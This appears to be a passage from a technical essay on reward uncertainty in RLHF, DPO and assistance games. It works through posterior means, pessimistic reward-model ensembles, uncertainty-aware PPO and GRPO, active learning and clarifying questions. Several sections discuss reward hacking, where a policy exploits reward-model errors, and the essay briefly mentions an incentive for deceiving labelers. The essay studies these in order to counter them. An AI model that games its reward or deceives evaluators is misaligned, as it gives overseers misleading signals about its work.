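| When learning about the reward stops | When reward-model training ends | When training on comparisons ends | When the person's actions no longer change the machine's belief |
| Reason to defer | Only that labelers may have preferred it | Only that labelers may have preferred it | The person may know something that would change the plan |
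| Model of the human | Bradley–Terry choices between two responses | The same | A policy for everything the person does, which can include teaching |
| Tractability | Needs reinforcement learning, but works at large scale | One classification loss | Exact only for small or special games |
| Evidence on large models | Extensive, from InstructGPT onward | Extensive | Little; the main large test, AssistanceZero, is in Minecraft |

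### When uncertainty changes the policy

Suppose that a developer keeps a posterior over w instead of a single estimate. For one prompt, the average of the KL-penalized objective over the posterior is

E_w[ Σ π(y) w(y) ] − β KL(π || π_ref) = Σ π(y) m(y) − β KL(π || π_ref),

where m(y) is the posterior mean of w(y). The two averages can trade places because the policy has to be the same for every w. The right side is the ordinary objective with m as the reward, so the optimum is π_ref(y) exp(m(y)/β)/Z. Two posteriors with the same means lead to the same policy, even if one is much more spread out than the other.

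A posterior can still improve the mean itself. In the earlier example, labelers compare A and B four times, and the prior is uniform over the rate at which they prefer A. If A wins all four, the posterior mean of the reward gap is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or 2.08, while the best-fitting gap is infinite. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the policy based on the mean then produces A 89% of the time, compared with 100% for DPO. If A wins three, the mean is 0.83 and the best fit is 1.10, so the policies produce A 70% and 75% of the time. Using the posterior mean would therefore fix DPO's trouble with one-sided comparisons.

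The spread begins to matter when the machine can learn something before it responds. A machine that finds out w can use a different policy for each w, and its value is the average of β log Z(w) instead of β log Z(m). The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a convex function of the rewards, so by Jensen's inequality

E_w[ β log Z(w) ] ≥ β log Z(m).

The difference is the most that the machine should give up to learn w. Suppose that A is worth 1 and B is worth either 3 or −1 with equal probability. At β = 1 and with equal reference probabilities, a machine that can't ask produces A and B equally often, for an objective of 1. A machine that has learned B's value produces the better response 88% of the time, for an average objective of 1.43. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 0.43. In the second phase of RLHF, the machine has nobody to ask, so the spread of possible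 values has no effect unless the developer makes the objective risk-averse.

### Averaging the likelihood rewards uncertainty

The Bayesian account of RLHF suggests another way to handle an uncertain reward, which is to average the likelihood exp(r/β) instead of the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work out the consequences. The probability of the optimality event O = 1 becomes E[exp(r(y)/β)], which gives the same policy as an effective reward of

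β log E[ exp(r(y)/β) ].

If r(y) is normally distributed with mean m and variance v, then E[exp(r/β)] = exp(m/β + v/(2β²)), so the effective reward is m + v/(2β).

Uncertainty about a response's reward therefore raises its effective reward. Suppose response A has a known reward of 1, while response B's reward has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. At β = 1, both have an effective reward of 1. At β = 0.1, B's effective reward is 5.5, and the policy multiplies the odds of B over A by e^45, even though B is worse on average.

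This happens because conditioning on O = 1 also changes the belief about the reward. An "optimal" response probably had a high reward, so the calculation raises its estimate of B's reward before choosing. The same error occurs in Levine's coin flip, where exact inference changed the odds of the coin. Hahami and colleagues call this use of an uncertain reward Bayesian-optimal under the assumed likelihood when robustness is not a concern. That is correct for the event O, but O is a stipulation, and a developer who wants a high expected reward minus the KL penalty should use m.

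### Ensembles and pessimism

To discourage reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model, Hahami and colleagues reverse the sign. They imagine an adversary that replaces the belief p about a response's reward with a worse one, Q, and pays β KL(Q || p) for the change. The effective reward is then

−β log E[ exp(−r(y)/β) ],

or m − v/(2β) for a normal distribution. As β grows, this approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest reward that the belief allows. Developers who train several reward models, called an ensemble, already use both of these rules, as well as a third that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

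Hahami and colleagues illustrate the rules with an ensemble of ten models, eight of which rate a suspicious response highly while two flag it. If the eight give it a score of 2 and the two give it −2, the effective rewards are as follows.

| Rule | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Average of exp(r/β) | 1.32 | 1.78 | 1.98 |
| Pessimistic, exact | 1.06 | −0.46 | −1.84 |
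| Pessimistic, normal formula | 1.06 | −0.22 | −13.02 |

The last number is far below the lowest score that any of the models gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate is off by about 71% with five models. They also set the strength of the pessimism equal to the KL coefficient β, although they acknowledge that the two serve different purposes. This seems hard to defend at the small values of β used in some recipes for training reasoning models. At β = 0.001, a standard deviation of only 0.1 in the scores lowers the effective reward by 5 points.

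Pessimism also depends on the constant added to each reward model's scores, which comparisons can't determine. Suppose two reward models are equally credible. The first gives A and B scores of 0 and 1, and the second gives them 0 and 3. At β = 0.2, the formula for a normal distribution gives pessimistic rewards of 0 for A and −0.5 for B, so the policy favors A. Now subtract 3 from both of the second model's scores. Its predictions about people's choices stay the same, and so does the difference between the mean rewards, but the pessimistic rewards become −7.1 for A and −0.1 for B, so the policy favors B. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure reward uncertainty, warns that arbitrary constants can inflate the spread of an ensemble, and adds a term to the training loss that keeps scores centered on zero.

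Reward models disagree in practice. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and their scores for one correct answer about who created Superman varied widely. In a simulation with three responses, optimizing noisy scores produced a policy worse than the starting one 39% of the time. Taking the variance into account reduced that rate to well under 1%.

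Banerjee and colleagues then changed PPO to multiply each response's KL penalty by the variance of its reward. They trained 80 policies with this version and 80 with ordinary PPO for each pairing of a language model with a reward source. The language models ranged from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The new policies' average rewards varied less from run to run. However, the "true" reward in these tests also came from a model, and the lower variation may partly be due to a stronger penalty. Some reward sources gave a range on a scale from 1 to 100. A range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which would set the KL coefficient to 33, compared with 1 in ordinary PPO. A penalty that strong would make the runs more alike even if the variances contained no information.

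*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip, and the reward model gives 20 to a long, repetitive answer and 8 to a good one. The group average is 9, so training makes the bad answer more likely and the good one slightly less likely. The paper's method predicts a range for each reward and gives less weight to responses with a wide range.

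On the least uncertain half of the test responses, the method's predictions explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variation in reward on three datasets, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best alternatives. Pan and colleagues also claim less reward hacking in their abstract, but these experiments measure only predictions on fixed data, and they leave broader tests of RLHF training to future work. They also note that the ranges could become unreliable if the policy's responses shift a lot, which is when a developer would need them.

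Two 2024 studies that Hahami and colleagues cite provide more direct evidence, since pessimistic ensembles reduced reward hacking in both. One of them also found that the models in an ensemble can share errors, and that taking the lowest score can be worse than taking the mean if the ensemble is small or its models are too similar. If the labelers' choices led every model to overrate long answers by similar amounts, taking the lowest score would not correct the error.

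Pessimism makes uncertainty affect what the machine does, as it does in an assistance game. But the machine avoids uncertain responses instead of resolving the uncertainty. In the off-switch example, where a plan is worth +10 or −8, the pessimistic value of the plan at β = 1 is −7.3, so a pessimistic machine would reject it and get 0. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and asking a person who knows whether the plan is good is worth 5.

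### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Active learning lets the machine choose the comparisons in the first phase. To choose well, it has to distinguish what the model hasn't learned from what people disagree about. If labelers have split 2,000 to 2,000 on a pair, one more comparison moves the estimated rate of preference from 50% to 50.01%. If nobody has compared another pair, the first comparison moves its estimate from 50% to 67%, assuming every rate was considered equally likely beforehand. A method that uses only the gap between two scores would treat both pairs alike. *RewardUQ* lists several papers that use this gap as their measure of uncertainty.

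The comparison should also be relevant to the policy, since ranking two responses it will never produce is of little use. As with XPO, uncertainty should count in a response's favor here, because a labeler will judge the response before any user sees it.

All of this relies on good estimates of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* tests four ways to produce them:

- an ensemble of small networks on top of one language model
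- an ensemble of lightweight add-ons throughout the language model
- a DPO policy with parts of its final layer randomly switched off, which gives a spread of implicit rewards
- a Bayesian posterior over the weights of a single linear layer

The tests used models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. The Bayesian layer came first in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. The model's size and starting point mattered most, and methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained to predict rewards. The benefit of size shrank as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models being overconfident. It cites earlier work suggesting that uncertainty estimates can reduce the cost of labeling, but it doesn't test this or use the estimates in reinforcement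 learning.

Even perfect active learning would restore only the ability to choose questions before deployment. A developer could use it to decide which labeler to ask about tax advice in general, but not to find out what a particular user meant by an ambiguous question.

### Clarifying questions and longer conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because it rewards single responses that labelers rate highly. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. Asking a question first leads to the correct answer but reduces its value to the user by 0.1. Over two turns, asking is worth 0.9, while guessing the more likely meaning is worth 0.6 on average. If labelers see only the first turn and rate a question 0.2 because it doesn't answer anything, training favors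 guessing.

Developers can instead reward the whole conversation. This restores learning after deployment, at least until the conversation ends, and accounts for how the user's next message depends on what the model writes. But the KL penalty may still keep the model from asking questions. If the reference policy asks a question once in 1,000 responses and otherwise guesses, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy asks only 2% of the time, even with the correct values of 0.9 for asking and 0.6 for guessing. Supervised training on examples of good questions would help because it changes the reference policy.

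Training on conversations also requires a person or program to play the user, with information about what the user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in a coding task, w could be a set of tests that the program should pass. A simulated user with access to the tests could then answer questions, and the tests would score the program. The reward would no longer depend on whether the program looked good to a labeler, which would remove the incentive for deception that Lang and colleagues analyzed. The quality of the training would depend on the tests and the simulated user. If the simulated user always answered clearly and never lost patience, the model would probably learn to ask too many questions.

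An early experiment supports the general idea. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained an agent together with a partner that knew the task, without giving the agent demonstrations or a reward function to learn the task from. The agent learned to seek information, and the pair learned to ask and answer questions. The agent and a human user together also did significantly better than a person alone. The tasks were much simpler than writing software, so the experiment shows that such behavior can emerge from training, but not how well the method would work for a language model.

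In a longer conversation, what a person wants may change in response to the assistant, a difficulty that a fixed set of comparisons doesn't have. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove learning guarantees, but these require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game begins. They also prove fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance when preferences adapt during the game.

### Inferring goals without an explicit belief

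A language model may not need to represent a belief about w explicitly. In an assistance game, the machine's belief is a function of what it has seen so far, so the best action is too. A network that maps the conversation directly to the best response would therefore be optimal, even if it did not store a probability for each w. If developers trained it on many users with different goals, it could learn to respond as though it were updating a belief.

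Ordinary RLHF may already teach some of this. A labeler who reads a beginner's question can prefer a simpler answer, so the policy learns to adjust its answers to clues in the prompt. The mean-reward result shows that this is enough for a single response, because the best policy depends only on the average reward given those clues. But single-response training gives the policy no incentive to gather more clues.

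The agents that Woodward and colleagues trained are evidence that information-seeking can emerge without a hand-built posterior, but other results suggest that predicting the goal explicitly, as AssistanceZero does, works better. PPO could easily build a Minecraft house when it knew the goal, but it was little help when it had to infer the goal, and AssistanceZero did much better. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict and act at the same time, from a very noisy reward.

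This may not apply to language models, because the PPO assistants started without any knowledge of people, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text in which people work out what others want. It may need much less help to infer a goal. But training on such text doesn't give it an incentive to ask questions, and a model that infers goals well from context could still guess in cases where it should ask.

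An implicit belief is also harder to inspect. A developer can see that an explicit prior gives no probability to some goal, but can find the same gap in a network only through its behavior. One test is to vary how much the answer to a clarifying question would matter and how much asking would burden the user, then check whether the model asks only when asking would be optimal in an assistance game.
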